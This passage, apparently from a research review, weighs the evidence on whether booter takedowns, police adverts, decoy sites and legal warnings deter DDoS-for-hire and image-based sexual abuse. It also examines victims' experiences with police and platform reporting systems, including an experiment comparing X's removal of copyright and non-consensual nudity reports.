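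Taking down a single site achieved much less. Webstresser was the largest booter when police seized its domain in April 2018 and arrested its alleged administrators in four countries. Attacks fell only after a fortnight and recovered three weeks later. Several small booters disappeared at the same time, probably because they had been reselling Webstresser's attacks under their own names.

In the Netherlands, attacks rose to 146 per cent above the expected level for four weeks. Dutch police had led the operation, and Collier and his colleagues presume that the attacks were reprisals. If they are right, the Netherlands was attacked for leading an operation that benefited other countries, which gives a police force some reason to leave the next takedown to another force.

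News of sentences had no consistent effect. Courts sentenced booter or botnet operators on six dates in the period, and only two of these coincided with a drop in attacks. The drop after the Mirai sentencing is the largest in the table, although the defendant received home confinement and community service instead of prison. It lasted eight weeks and ended almost exactly when the ten-week drop linked to the FBI's December seizures began. Attacks were already about 40 per cent below the expected level before the seizures, so it is hard to say how much the seizures added. The booters' own totals did fall sharply immediately afterwards.

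The longest drop in attacks came after HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum, removed the section where booters advertised and customers compared them. Its owner did this in October 2016 after a phone call with an FBI agent, without an arrest or court case. Attacks were 30 per cent below the expected level for 13 weeks, and in the UK they were 48 per cent below it for 15 weeks. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before it closed in 2018. However, police had arrested the alleged operators of vDOS a few weeks before the section was removed, and a botnet had just knocked Twitter and Netflix offline, so customers may have had other reasons to stay away.

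Customers need to find a working site and believe that using it is safe. Closing many sites at once, or the place where they all advertise, makes a working site harder to find.

### Warning people who search for an attack

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency, Britain's police agency for serious and organised crime, bought Google adverts warning that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The adverts appeared when someone in the UK searched for booter-related terms. Such adverts reach people before they buy an attack, unlike warning messages shown to intruders already inside a computer.

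The comparison with the United States, where the adverts did not appear, resembles a difference-in-differences analysis. Collier and colleagues indexed both countries' figures to 100 in June 2016 and measured the slope of each trend.

| | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Slope during 2017 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Slope during the adverts | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Change | −3.3 | +1.5 |

The British slope fell by 4.8 points relative to the American trend. Attacks on the UK stopped growing but did not drop, which suggests that the adverts put off new customers and had little effect on existing ones. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the adverts at a few thousand pounds.

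Vu and colleagues also say the effect vanished shortly after the adverts ended. In the 2019 data, UK attacks stayed flat until August 2018, about two months after the last advert, and then rose steeply. That would fit a warning that works only on people who are about to buy their first attack, since new people reach that point every month.

The evidence comes from one country and one campaign, and other police and court action took place around the same time as the adverts. A British court sentenced a 19-year-old over vDOS on 19 December 2017, just before the adverts began. Police were also visiting and warning young people who had bought or looked into attacks.

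Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, tested whether the result held elsewhere. They studied seven campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, using more than two million attacks recorded by the same honeypots. For each campaign, they compared the country running the adverts with three or four that ran none.

| Campaign | Estimated change in attacks | Statistically significant |
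|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, January to April 2021 | +6% | No |
| Netherlands, August to December 2021 | +30% | Yes |
| Denmark, from December 2021 | −27% | No |
| Finland, from December 2021 | +14% | No |
| Norway, from December 2021 | −7% | No |
| Portugal, from December 2021 | −36% | Yes |
| Sweden, from December 2021 | +3% | No |

The two significant results point in opposite directions, and neither is very reliable. The second Dutch campaign followed the first by four months, so the first may have affected the comparison period for the second. In Portugal, weekly estimates show attacks above the level of the last week before the campaign, because that week had unusually few attacks.

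The study found no clear benefit, but it could easily have missed one. Given its standard error, the estimate for Denmark is consistent with anything from a fall of about half to a rise of 12 per cent. An advert can also deter only people in the country where it appears, whereas the honeypots record the victims' locations. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite data from one booter in which 48 per cent of the attacks on the Netherlands came from the Netherlands. If that share is typical, adverts that stopped a fifth of Dutch customers would cut attacks on the country by only about 10 per cent, which would be hard to detect in such noisy data.

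The European campaigns also differed from the British one. Some of their adverts appealed to fellow players' disapproval instead of the law, and the third campaign also covered hacking. Google ended the Norwegian campaign early because it judged that the advertiser had broken its rules. Moneva and Leukfeldt think the home visits, or the visits and adverts together, may explain the British result. That seems likely enough that the British result should not count as proof that telling people about an offence reduces it.

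### Two waves of seizures

A much larger operation began on 14 December 2022. The FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. American prosecutors charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. In a second wave on 5 May 2023, the authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had also targeted in December. The seized domains then led to a warning page hosted by Vu and colleagues, which let them see who visited.

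Twenty-five of the 48 booters came back after the first wave, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 came back after the second wave, in a median of 42 hours. Most registered a nearly identical name with a different ending. The nine booters that lost a domain in both waves got faster at this, and the second time they took a median of one hour to go from registering a new name to having a working site. The share of seized domains with American registrations fell from 88 per cent in the first wave to 69 per cent in the second, which may mean that operators were moving out of reach.

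The revived sites opened quickly but received 80 to 90 per cent less traffic than the old ones had. Few visitors seem to have been experienced criminals, since only about 2 per cent of visits came through a public proxy or VPN and none came through Tor, a network that hides the user's location. Three quarters of the visitors' IP addresses were recorded at only one of the seized sites, so many customers may have known of no other booter.

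Attack counts are less encouraging. Vu and colleagues report that the first wave cut attacks by 20 to 40 per cent, but that attacks recovered within about six weeks. They used four datasets, including alerts from customers of Netscout, which sells protection against attacks. The percentages below are converted from the coefficients of their models, which allow for trend and season. Asterisks mark statistically significant results. The last column shows the same test for the previous Christmas, when there was no comparable takedown.

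| Source of the count | First wave, December 2022 | Second wave, May 2023 | Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge honeypots | −39%* | +27% | −37%* |
| AmpPot, another set of honeypots | −43%* | −33% | +24% |
| Netscout, attacks of the kind booters mostly use | −16%* | +3% | −18%* |
| Netscout, other attacks | −1% | +3% | −20%* |
| Booters' own totals | −13%* | 0% | −9% |

Only the percentage changes can be compared between sources, because the absolute counts differ so much. Before the first wave, booters claimed about 55 million attacks a week, while the Cambridge honeypots recorded about 45,000.

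The Christmas column weakens the case that the first wave reduced attacks. In two of the four sources, attacks of the kind booters mostly use fell about as much in 2021, when there were no seizures, as they did in 2022. Police time their operations for December because they expect more attacks during the school holidays, so the effect of a takedown is hard to separate from the effect of the season. Vu and his colleagues accept that their estimate is an upper bound on the takedown's effect. But attacks fell in all four sources in 2022 and in only two in 2021, which is a reason to think the takedown had some effect.

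The second wave, in May, avoids this problem, and it had no detectable effect in any source. The honeypot estimates are too imprecise to mean much, but the booters' own totals rule out a change of more than about 9 per cent in either direction.

Visits to the seized booters' websites collapsed and stayed low, but the number of attacks recovered. One explanation is that the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, kept operating through both waves of seizures, while new small services replaced others. Another possibility is that most of the lost visitors were casual customers who bought few attacks.

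### Decoy sites and distrust

Before the first wave, the National Crime Agency also set up fake booters. Anyone who registered with one received a warning that attacks are illegal, and police visited a small number of those who registered. The agency revealed the sites in March 2023 so that customers would suspect that other booters might also belong to the police.

The fake sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, so few people can have met one directly. Visits peaked at 1,234 on 30 December 2022, and within about a week the sites were almost inactive. Any larger effect would have to come from rumours about the sites, and there is some sign of this. HackForums users warned each other about the traps, and Vu and colleagues found more talk of arrest and far fewer claims that booters are legal than researchers had found five years earlier. But there were few posts, and there was no matching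 lasting change in attack counts.

Police forces had run criminal marketplaces before, mainly to collect evidence. In 2017, Dutch officers secretly ran the drug market Hansa while customers moved there from a market the authorities had closed. Entrapment is less of a concern when a decoy site warns visitors than when it gathers evidence for a prosecution.

### Operation PowerOFF since 2024

Operation PowerOFF, the international campaign behind these seizures, has continued. In December 2024, police in 15 countries closed 27 booters and arrested three administrators in France and Germany, according to the National Crime Agency. A much larger action followed on 13 April 2026. According to Europol figures reported in the Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026), it involved 21 countries, four arrests, 25 search warrants, 53 domains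 and more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to identified users. Investigators used seized data to identify millions of user accounts, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions.

Police now rely mainly on warnings, issuing nearly 19,000 for every arrest, though the 75,000 letters reached only a small fraction of the accounts. Police could not prosecute customers in such numbers, and many are probably minors. A personal letter may also work better than an advert because it shows recipients that the police know who they are. That would raise the perceived certainty of being caught, the part of deterrence with the best evidence, at very little cost per person.

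The U.S. Justice Department described the American contribution in a press release in April 2026. Officials seized eight domains and ran search adverts with the Dutch police, this time aimed at people in the United States and elsewhere. Over four years, federal prosecutors had charged more than 11 people in Anchorage and Los Angeles, and the authorities had seized more than 100 domains. The department describes the earlier cases as a success, but these figures count charges and seizures and don't measure the number of attacks.

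NightmareStresser was one of the booters that survived. Greig (2026) reports in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* that the authorities seized one of its domains in 2022 and had to seize the service again in September 2026. By then it advertised itself as the longest-running platform of its kind, and security experts had said it had more than 550,000 users. Greig reports hundreds of attacks since 2022, but Markovic (2026), in *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services*, reports hundreds of thousands, which is far more plausible for a business of that size.

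Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, reports that the number of attacks may be falling and that law enforcement has had an effect, but that larger botnets and hijacked cloud servers have made attacks more intense. Damage could therefore rise even as the number of attacks falls, because one very large attack can take down a hospital or an internet provider that a hundred small ones would not disrupt.

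### What the existing offence contributed

Takedowns reduce attacks for a few weeks, so police would have to repeat them to keep attacks down. If each operation worked for ten weeks, as the FBI's appeared to in 2018, police would need about five a year. The second wave of 2023 suggests that later takedowns would achieve less, because the operators who remained were the most committed and had practised moving. *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper article by researchers involved in the 2025 study, argues that brief disruptions are still worthwhile during school holidays, when attacks are most common. It also argues that it would be a gain if booters became niche services for committed criminals instead of casual tools for teenagers. Both arguments are reasonable, but the second describes a long-term change in the market that does not yet appear in the attack counts.

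The studies contain less evidence about what creating an offence achieves. No one had counted attacks before they became illegal, and the comparisons are between countries where they were already crimes. The one piece of indirect evidence comes from 2014 research, which found that booter operators were unconcerned about the police and that many customers wrongly believed they were breaking no law. Britain's Parliament had amended the Computer Misuse Act eight years earlier to cover such attacks clearly. Creating the offence had evidently not been enough to make the people most likely to commit it aware of it, which fits Nadler's view that people assume the law matches their own moral intuitions. Collier and colleagues argue that the British adverts and takedowns worked less by changing anyone's calculation of risk than by undermining customers' widespread belief that booting is harmless and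 more or less legal.

The seizures, arrests and warnings still required an offence, but the police also depended on private companies. Cloudflare and Namecheap, which supplied many booters with protection and domain names, helped suspend and redirect the seized addresses. Google has received at least 25 requests from the National Crime Agency to remove booters from its search results, where they have almost disappeared. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* that arresting and sentencing individuals had little lasting effect on attacks, and that police did better when they worked through the companies that run internet infrastructure.

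Some companies can act against booters without a police operation or prosecution, although they may find it easier to refuse a customer whose trade is plainly a crime. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 per cent of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. The ban reduced vDOS's business, but the booter probably remained profitable until the police arrested its alleged operators.

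A direct test of whether passing a law reduces attacks would need a country to outlaw booters for the first time, or extend its law to their customers, while its neighbours do not. The honeypot records go back to 2014 and cover every country, so they provide the baseline that is missing for image abuse. But many of the attackers would live abroad, so a law that stopped every attacker at home might remove only about half of the attacks on that country.

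## Experiments and surveys on what deters offenders

Many booter customers did not know they were breaking the law, so telling them might stop some of them. Researchers can test this by showing a legal warning to a random selection of people who are about to offend. Any later difference between those who saw the warning and those who didn't should be due to the warning. These experiments are better evidence of cause than comparisons between countries or years, but they usually measure something small, such as a click or a typed command. Surveys can cover the conduct itself, but they depend on offenders' own accounts.

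### Warnings on decoy computers

The best-known experiments used decoy computers on the network of a large American university. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set each decoy to reject 150 to 200 passwords before letting an intruder in. They then randomly assigned the computer to display a warning at login or no warning. The warning mentioned monitoring, criminal and civil penalties, and the possibility that the university would pass evidence to the police. Intruders could return for 30 days, after which the researchers wiped the computer.

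In the first experiment, in 2011, intruders broke into 86 computers about a thousand times. Those who saw the warning were no more likely to leave within five seconds and came back just as often, but their sessions were shorter. A second experiment with 502 computers also found shorter sessions, although the effect was weaker on computers with fast connections. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence: offenders still commit the crime but limit it to reduce the risk of being caught.

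Later studies looked at what intruders did after breaking into a computer. In *The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system*, Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) displayed a shorter message about continuous surveillance on some of 660 computers. Intruders who saw it were less likely to type commands during longer first sessions, but there was no significant difference across all first sessions. They were also as likely as other intruders to return.

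Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, counted commands for exploring the computer and changing who could use its files. The warning reduced these commands among intruders with ordinary accounts, but not among those with administrative accounts, who control the whole machine. Any deterrent effect was therefore limited to the intruders who could do the least damage. Holt (2017), in *On the Value of Honeypots to Produce Policy Recommendations*, points out that the administrative group was about three quarters of the sample and was more likely to change who could use files after a warning.

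Testa's experiment has the same dates, number of network addresses and number of computers as Maimon's second one, so the two papers probably analyse the same experiment. The researchers also tested many outcomes, so an occasional significant result is likely by chance. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's service for rating crime prevention programmes, rates the warnings "Ineffective", but notes a small effect on how long intruders stayed.

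### Were the intruders people?

This interpretation assumes that intruders read the warning. In *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things*, Vetterl (2020) repeated the first experiment on the same university network for a year and added a third group of computers that displayed meaningless Latin text of the same length as the warning. If intruders were reacting to the legal threat, the Latin text should have had no effect.

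The table compares how quickly sessions ended with each message and with no message. A value of 1 means no difference, and 2 means sessions with the message ended at twice the rate.

| Message | First session on each computer | All sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Legal warning | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| Meaningless Latin | 1.06 | 1.50 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Vetterl concludes that warnings have no deterrent effect, but the figures support this better for first sessions than for all sessions. In the original experiment, a warning more than doubled the rate at which first sessions ended. Vetterl's 95 per cent range for that ratio is about 0.9 to 1.5, which excludes a doubling. For all sessions, the original increase was 29 per cent, which is compatible with Vetterl's range of about 0.8 to 2.4. The better evidence against deterrence is that the Latin text appeared to shorten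 sessions at least as much as the legal warning did.

Most of the intruders were probably programs. In Vetterl's experiment, 3,619 of the 3,795 sessions involved no live typing, and the other 176 came from 25 internet addresses. Such programs guess passwords, log in and look for the symbols that show a computer is ready to accept commands. A long block of unexpected text can confuse them, whatever it means. The Mirai botnet's software reads replies into a 256-character buffer, and the warning was 609 characters long.

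In a separate experiment that began some months earlier, Vetterl set up 50 decoys at the University of Cambridge and asked everyone who guessed a password to type a single digit, which people can do easily and simple programs cannot. Over a year, intruders logged in with a correct password 78,493 times and typed the digit 99 times. Vetterl invited those 99 to take a survey about their motives and their views of the law. Four opened the link, and none completed the survey.

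Vetterl cites a 2011 study in which only 153 sessions, out of more than half a million connection attempts, looked human. This weakens any reply from Maimon and colleagues that more intruders were human at that time. Intruders also had to enter at least 150 wrong passwords, which would have put off most people working by hand. Because too few people took part, these experiments show little about whether hackers fear the law, and they do not show that warnings fail to deter people.

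### Warnings to men looking for sexual images

Two Australian experiments avoided this problem by recruiting through a men's fitness website and excluding automated visits. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) describes both. The researchers ran the website and placed fake advertisements on it. The first experiment advertised "barely legal" pornography, as a lawful stand-in for child sexual abuse material. Of the men who clicked, 73 per cent of those shown no warning tried to enter the advertised site, compared with 50 per cent of those shown a message about police monitoring or criminal law.

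The second experiment, which is closer to image abuse, advertised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The 528 people who clicked were probably mostly men aged 18 to 32. The site randomly sent some straight to its front page and first showed the others a warning from Australia's online safety regulator that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. One version of the warning added a cartoon of a man being arrested.

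| | No warning | Text warning | Text and cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked the advertisement | 102 | 177 | 249 |
| Reached the front page | 96 | 98 | 117 |
| Tried to enter | 61 | 76 | 94 |
| Share of clickers who tried to enter | 60% | 43% | 38% |

Men who saw either warning were about a third less likely to try to enter the site than men who saw none. The difference between the two versions could be due to chance. This is the strongest experimental evidence that a legal message can turn people away from a site built for sharing sexual images, because the men were randomly assigned to see a warning or not and did not know they were being watched.

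The experiment is weaker evidence that fewer images would have been shared. Nobody could upload a picture, because the site showed a maintenance notice to anyone who tried to enter. Among men who reached the front page, about 79 per cent of those who had seen a warning tried to enter, compared with 64 per cent of those who had not. The warning therefore seems to have turned away the less determined visitors. If those men were only curious about the pornography, uploads might have fallen by much less than a third.

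The experiment also had no equivalent of Vetterl's Latin text. Warned men had to get past an extra screen, and some people would give up at that point whatever text it showed. The warning was about images of people who look under 18, not adults photographed or exposed without consent. Prichard and colleagues expect a warning about adult image abuse to work even better, but did not test one. Some men may have left because they feared the site contained child abuse material, a fear that a warning about adults might not provoke.

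Google has tested messages on a much larger scale. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google employees and outside specialists, examined a notice shown above the results when someone seems to be looking for such material. The old notice mainly told people how to report illegal images. In February 2025 Google replaced it in eleven regions with one that kept the legal warning but emphasised the consequences for the searcher and offered confidential help. Further searches of the same kind in the same session fell by 3.8 percentage points compared with the old version. On average, 0.73 per cent of people who saw the notice clicked through to a source of help.

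Both versions mentioned illegality, so the result measures the benefit of a better message, not the benefit of adding a legal warning. The notice also reaches people who are not offenders, such as someone following a news story. But a small change can still matter because Google shows the notice about 20 million times a month. The study could not tell whether people who stopped searching on Google continued elsewhere.

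On Pornhub, 82 per cent of users who received a warning after searching for child abuse material did not search for it again in that session. This figure alone does not show how many would have stopped without the warning. Umbach and colleagues also cite evidence that such searches fell when the site added a chatbot directing people to help.

### Appeals to friends and appeals to the law

A message meant to deter offenders does not have to be about punishment. Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon (2022), in *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime*, worked with the Dutch police to compare four Google adverts aimed at people searching for ways to attack online games. The adverts ran for 14 weeks in early 2021, and Google rotated them among searches. Their headlines used the term DDoS, which stands for distributed denial of service.

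| Headline | Appeal | Share of viewers who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| "DDoS ruins it for everyone" | Friends' disapproval | 9.3% |
| "A DDoS attack is illegal" | Criminal law | 7.6% |
| "Do you want to DDoS a game?" | Curiosity | 7.0% |
| "Play fair; losers do DDoS" | Fair competition | 5.4% |

The advert about friends did significantly better than the legal one. But the adverts were rotated rather than randomly assigned, and Google showed some more than twice as often as others. Clicks are also a poor measure of deterrence, because someone who reads that an attack is illegal and gives up has no reason to click. The most effective warning could therefore have the lowest click rate. About 85 per cent of those who clicked left the linked page immediately, and the rest stayed about 17 seconds on average.

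The campaign appears to be the first of the two Dutch ones that Moneva and Leukfeldt later evaluated. People noticed the adverts, but attacks on the Netherlands did not fall detectably.

### Surveys of perceived risk

Deterrence depends on what people believe about the risk of punishment, so researchers need surveys to measure those beliefs. They usually ask respondents how likely they think they are to be caught and whether they have committed the offence. Offenders typically give lower estimates than non-offenders, which looks like evidence that fear of punishment prevents crime.

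The same pattern can arise without any deterrence. Suppose 1,000 people all think the chance of being caught sharing an intimate image is 20 per cent, and 200 of them share one for reasons unrelated to risk. Police catch ten, who raise their estimate to 60 per cent, while the other 190 lower theirs to 5 per cent. A survey taken afterwards would find that offenders put the risk at about 8 per cent on average and everyone else at 20 per cent. Criminologists call this the experiential effect, because the experience of offending changes people's beliefs about the risk.

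Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about risk first and about offending months later, but people who had already offended before the first interview will still have lower estimates of the risk. Friends who offend can also both encourage a person to join in and convince them that nobody gets caught. Changing beliefs about risk may not be enough to reduce offending. In one of the studies Nagin reviewed, young men came to think jail was more likely when they reached adulthood, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less.

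Researchers have also asked people which warnings would stop them. Umbach and colleagues describe a survey by Ó Ciardha and others that asked respondents, some of whom admitted illegal or borderline conduct, to rank possible search warnings. Respondents thought messages about the law and the harm to victims would deter best, while messages that reduced distress and gave people confidence would do more to get people to seek help. Prichard and colleagues cite an American study in which adolescents thought a warning that "police may be called" would be less effective than adults did. That study concerned legal pornography, where the threat was hard to believe. A truthful warning about image abuse might persuade more teenagers.

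Such rankings help researchers choose which messages to test, but people are poor judges of what would change their own behaviour. Respondents may also name the law because it seems the respectable answer.

### People who make or share intimate images

A further difficulty with surveys of image abuse is that few people admit to it. In *Non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery* (2024), Umbach, Henry and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries about sexual deepfakes. About 2.2 per cent said they had been victims, and 1.8 per cent admitted to making or sharing them or to similar conduct. Some of those who admitted it lived in countries with specific laws against it, and the researchers took this as a sign that such laws are not enough to deter people.

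The survey's finding that 1.8 per cent of its 16,000 respondents reported committing the abuse suggests that the laws do not deter everyone, which is true of every criminal law. Even a law that had halved the abuse would leave some offenders. The survey could not easily have compared countries either, because 1.8 per cent is only about 290 people, or 29 per country on average. Some of them may also have acted before their country's law took effect.

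An offender's motive affects how much a warning could do. In the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative survey that Sales and Magaldi cite, most people who had shared images without consent said they were just sharing them with friends. If that is true, many offenders might stop on learning that they were committing a crime or hurting someone. But "sharing with friends" is a more flattering answer than revenge, so the survey probably overstates the number of people who meant no harm. It also doesn't establish whether they knew the law, since a person can share an image casually while knowing that it is illegal.

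Better evidence is most needed on teenagers. Prichard and colleagues cite an Australian survey in which 6 per cent of respondents under 18 had sent a sexual image of someone else without their consent, and many of the suspects in South Korea's sexual deepfake cases have been teenagers. Yet the Australian experiments could not recruit minors, for legal and ethical reasons. Prichard and colleagues think their results apply to 15- to 17-year-olds because the message was simple and true. That is plausible, but a teenager deciding whether to forward a picture to a group chat is under different pressure from an adult who is alone and has clicked on an advertisement.

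Where a warning appears also matters. Nagaraj Rao and Thakur, in *Think Twice Before You Search*, apply warnings to people who search for intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones. That might reduce the audience for such images, but someone who already has a picture of a classmate and an app that can turn it into a fake nude does not need to search. A warning to that person would have to come from the app, which has a commercial reason not to show one, or from the service they use to send the result.

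## What happens to victims: reporting, recovery and removal of images

A warning can only influence people who have not yet shared a picture. Once a picture is online, a law can still reduce harm by helping the victim recover or getting the picture deleted. The evidence on both comes mainly from interviews with victims and tests of platforms' systems for reporting abuse.

### Harm that outlasts the act

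The largest interview study, *Seeking Justice and Redress for Victim-Survivors of Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (Rackley, McGlynn and colleagues, 2021), covers 75 victims, 25 each from the UK, Australia and New Zealand. It describes what many of them went through as a "social rupture", a break between their lives before and after the abuse. Many said the harm did not end, because the pictures were still in circulation and each new viewing felt like a fresh violation. Many had left social media, which cut them off from friends and damaged their working lives. About a third of the abuse took place within a wider pattern of violence by a partner. *'It's Torture for the Soul'* (McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues) also draws on 75 interviews from these countries, evidently the same interviews, so the two articles report one study.

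If the harm lasts as long as the images circulate, deleting them could reduce it even if the number of offences stayed the same.

The interviews are good evidence of how the abuse can hurt people, but not of how often it does. The victims volunteered after seeing paid Facebook adverts or notices from charities, universities and social media groups, and those it hurt badly may be more willing to talk about it. Sixty-seven of the 75 were women and 51 were under 30.

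In a survey of more than 6,000 people in the same three countries, 37 per cent had experienced at least one form of the abuse, and 18.7 per cent had received threats to share a picture. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a study of police investigations, cites a survey of 16,000 people by Umbach and others in which 22.6 per cent had experienced the abuse, rising to 33 per cent among people under 35. These figures count abuse at any point in a person's life, so a new law would barely change them.

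A more useful figure comes from a 2023/2024 survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) reports its finding that more than 2.3 million women, a little under 2 per cent of American women, had had intimate images shared without their consent, apparently within the past year. Repeating it could show whether the share is falling, although the survey does not separate photographs from sexual deepfakes.

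Even a good prevalence figure can fail to reflect changes in harm. Rackley and colleagues note that several studies have found similar rates of victimisation among men and women, but that women often suffer much more because of the shame attached to women's sexuality. If a law reduced abuse mainly among those who suffer least from it, prevalence would fall but most of the harm would remain.

### Going to the police

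Henry, Gavey and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 victims in New Zealand for *'Devastating, like it broke me'* and found that few had formally reported the abuse to the police. In an American study, *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people, and the police had been involved in five of their cases. Neither sample provides a reporting rate that can replace the 20 per cent assumed in the earlier estimate of attrition. Li and colleagues recruited people who had tried to report images to platforms, who are probably more willing than most victims to ask for help. Some victims also cannot report the abuse because they never learn that anyone took or shared a picture.

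In the English police data, nearly a third of cases ended because the victim withdrew or did not support the case. The interviews suggest reasons, although no one seems to have followed a group of victims through a prosecution and asked why they stopped. Vicky, a British victim whose boyfriend had shared her pictures, felt the officers saw her as "just a girl sending nudes out" who should have been more careful. Victims may also have to describe the abuse repeatedly and give the images to the police, so more strangers see them.

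Li and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than 30 per cent of adults who had reported image abuse to the police found doing so helpful. The others complained that officers played down the abuse, blamed them or did nothing. If 20 out of 100 victims went to the police, fewer than 6 would find it helpful and more than 14 would not. A campaign that doubled reporting without changing how officers respond would double both numbers.

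An unhelpful response may also harm victims. Psychologists use the term "institutional betrayal" for the harm an organisation adds when it dismisses, blames or neglects someone who turned to it after a traumatic event. Studies of schools, armed forces and other institutions link it to worse mental health than the original event alone would explain. If police responses have the same effect, a new offence that leads more victims to report could make some of them worse off, at least until officers are trained.

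Whether prosecution itself helps or hurts victims is largely unknown. Nobody appears to have compared how well victims recover when their cases reach court and when they do not. A simple comparison would mislead anyway, because cases that reach court probably differ from the others in seriousness and strength of evidence.

*Seeking justice*, a book chapter by Rackley, Henry and colleagues, identifies four ideas of justice among the victims interviewed: punishing the offender, enforcing the law, having the harm recognised, and regaining control. A conviction can provide the first two and perhaps the third, but it does little to restore control because copies of the images can stay online. Some victims may therefore withdraw because they have got what they wanted another way, or have realised that a trial will not provide it. That would make the withdrawal rate an imperfect measure of police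 failure.

In principle, civil claims let victims control their case. The US Congress gave victims a federal right to sue in 2022. But Li and colleagues describe civil remedies as often unaffordable, and say less legal and financial help is available than for victims of partner violence. Three of their 13 participants had been through the civil courts, and one was still trying to get images deleted when interviewed.

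### Would a law keep people online?

Citron and Penney's claim that a law can encourage victims to stay online is based on a survey that Penney ran in March 2015 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He discarded incomplete or rushed responses and kept 1,212 of 1,296, from 608 women, 600 men and four people who did not give their gender. Respondents read that the government had introduced tough civil and criminal penalties for posting content with intent to harass or intimidate someone, and then said whether this would make them more or less likely to do various things online.

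| Activity | Law would have no effect, or make it more likely | Everyone else | Women's answers compared with men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend time online | 87% | 13% | +0.15 |
| Speak or write about certain topics | 62% | 38% | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Share things they had made | 67% | 33% | +0.12 |
| Contribute to social networks | 56% | 44% | +0.15 |

The last column comes from a regression that controls for age, education, income, internet use and privacy concerns. If adjacent answers were scored one point apart, a difference of 0.15 is about a seventh of the distance between them, for example from "no impact" to "somewhat more likely".

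Citron and Penney take these figures as a sign that such laws encourage speech more than they chill it. The second column does not support this well, because it combines people who would do more with people who would do the same. The third column, which presumably consists mostly of people who would do less, contains 44 per cent of respondents for social networks. The survey also found that 69 per cent agreed the law would make them more careful about what they said in some contexts. Citron and Penney think extra care online may not be a bad thing, but a critic of the law could fairly call it a chilling effect.

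The result for women is also limited because the regression compares women with men, not women with and without the law. Suppose men's average answer was 0.40 points below "no impact" and women's was 0.25 points below. Women would score 0.15 higher, as in the table, even though both groups said they would contribute less. To show that a law frees women to speak, the survey would need to report an average for women that is above "no impact".

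Stated intentions are also a weak guide to behaviour. Respondents had just read a description of the law, while most people learn little about new offences, and the survey did not single out people who had been harassed. In interviews with victims, Li and colleagues found that platforms' responses to reports drove many of them off services they had relied on for safety and friendship. A law might encourage victims to return, but that encouragement may not last if nobody answers their reports.

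### Identical images, two ways to report them

Most victims who contact a platform want the image removed. Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting steps on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search, and found that most of the platforms did not immediately hide a reported image. Sometimes a report hid the image only from the person who reported it.

The victims Li and colleagues interviewed faced more basic obstacles. One had to choose impersonation, harassment or sexual content as the reason for a report, although the abuse involved all three. Another could not report her abuser on Reddit because she had blocked and then unblocked him. A third, who no longer had copies of the stolen pictures, had to find them on the website and submit screenshots, then repeat this five times after failed reports and new uploads.

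Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested how much the legal basis of a report matters. They used AI to make nude pictures of five fictional women, checked with facial recognition and image searches that the faces matched no real person, and posted each picture on X from ten new accounts. They then reported all 50 posts, posing as the women depicted. For each picture, they reported five posts as non-consensual nudity, which X's rules prohibit, and five as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law that requires platforms to act promptly on valid copyright notices.

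| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images removed within three weeks | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | None removed |
| Accounts temporarily suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain a split this clean. X seemed to deal with reports in batches, so the 50 images are not 50 separate tests, but even counting only the ten accounts, chance would produce this split less than once in a hundred tries. X also had no better evidence in the copyright cases, since both kinds of report gave it only a stranger's word about the picture. The obvious explanation is that X can be liable for ignoring a copyright notice, while ignoring its own policy had no consequences for it.

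The two routes differed in other ways. The copyright form required a street address, a link to the original picture and a legal declaration, while the nudity form required official identification. The copyright reports also went in about a week later. Neither group of posts had much of an audience, since the new accounts had hardly any followers and the posts averaged eight views. X might have reacted faster to a picture that was spreading, but it still deleted one group within 25 hours.

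Few victims can rely on the faster route, a copyright complaint. Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, which rules out pictures taken by a partner or a hidden camera, and the victim of a sexual deepfake did not make the image. X also forwards the complaint, including the complainant's name and address, to the person who posted the picture. That could be more dangerous than the picture for someone hiding from a former partner.

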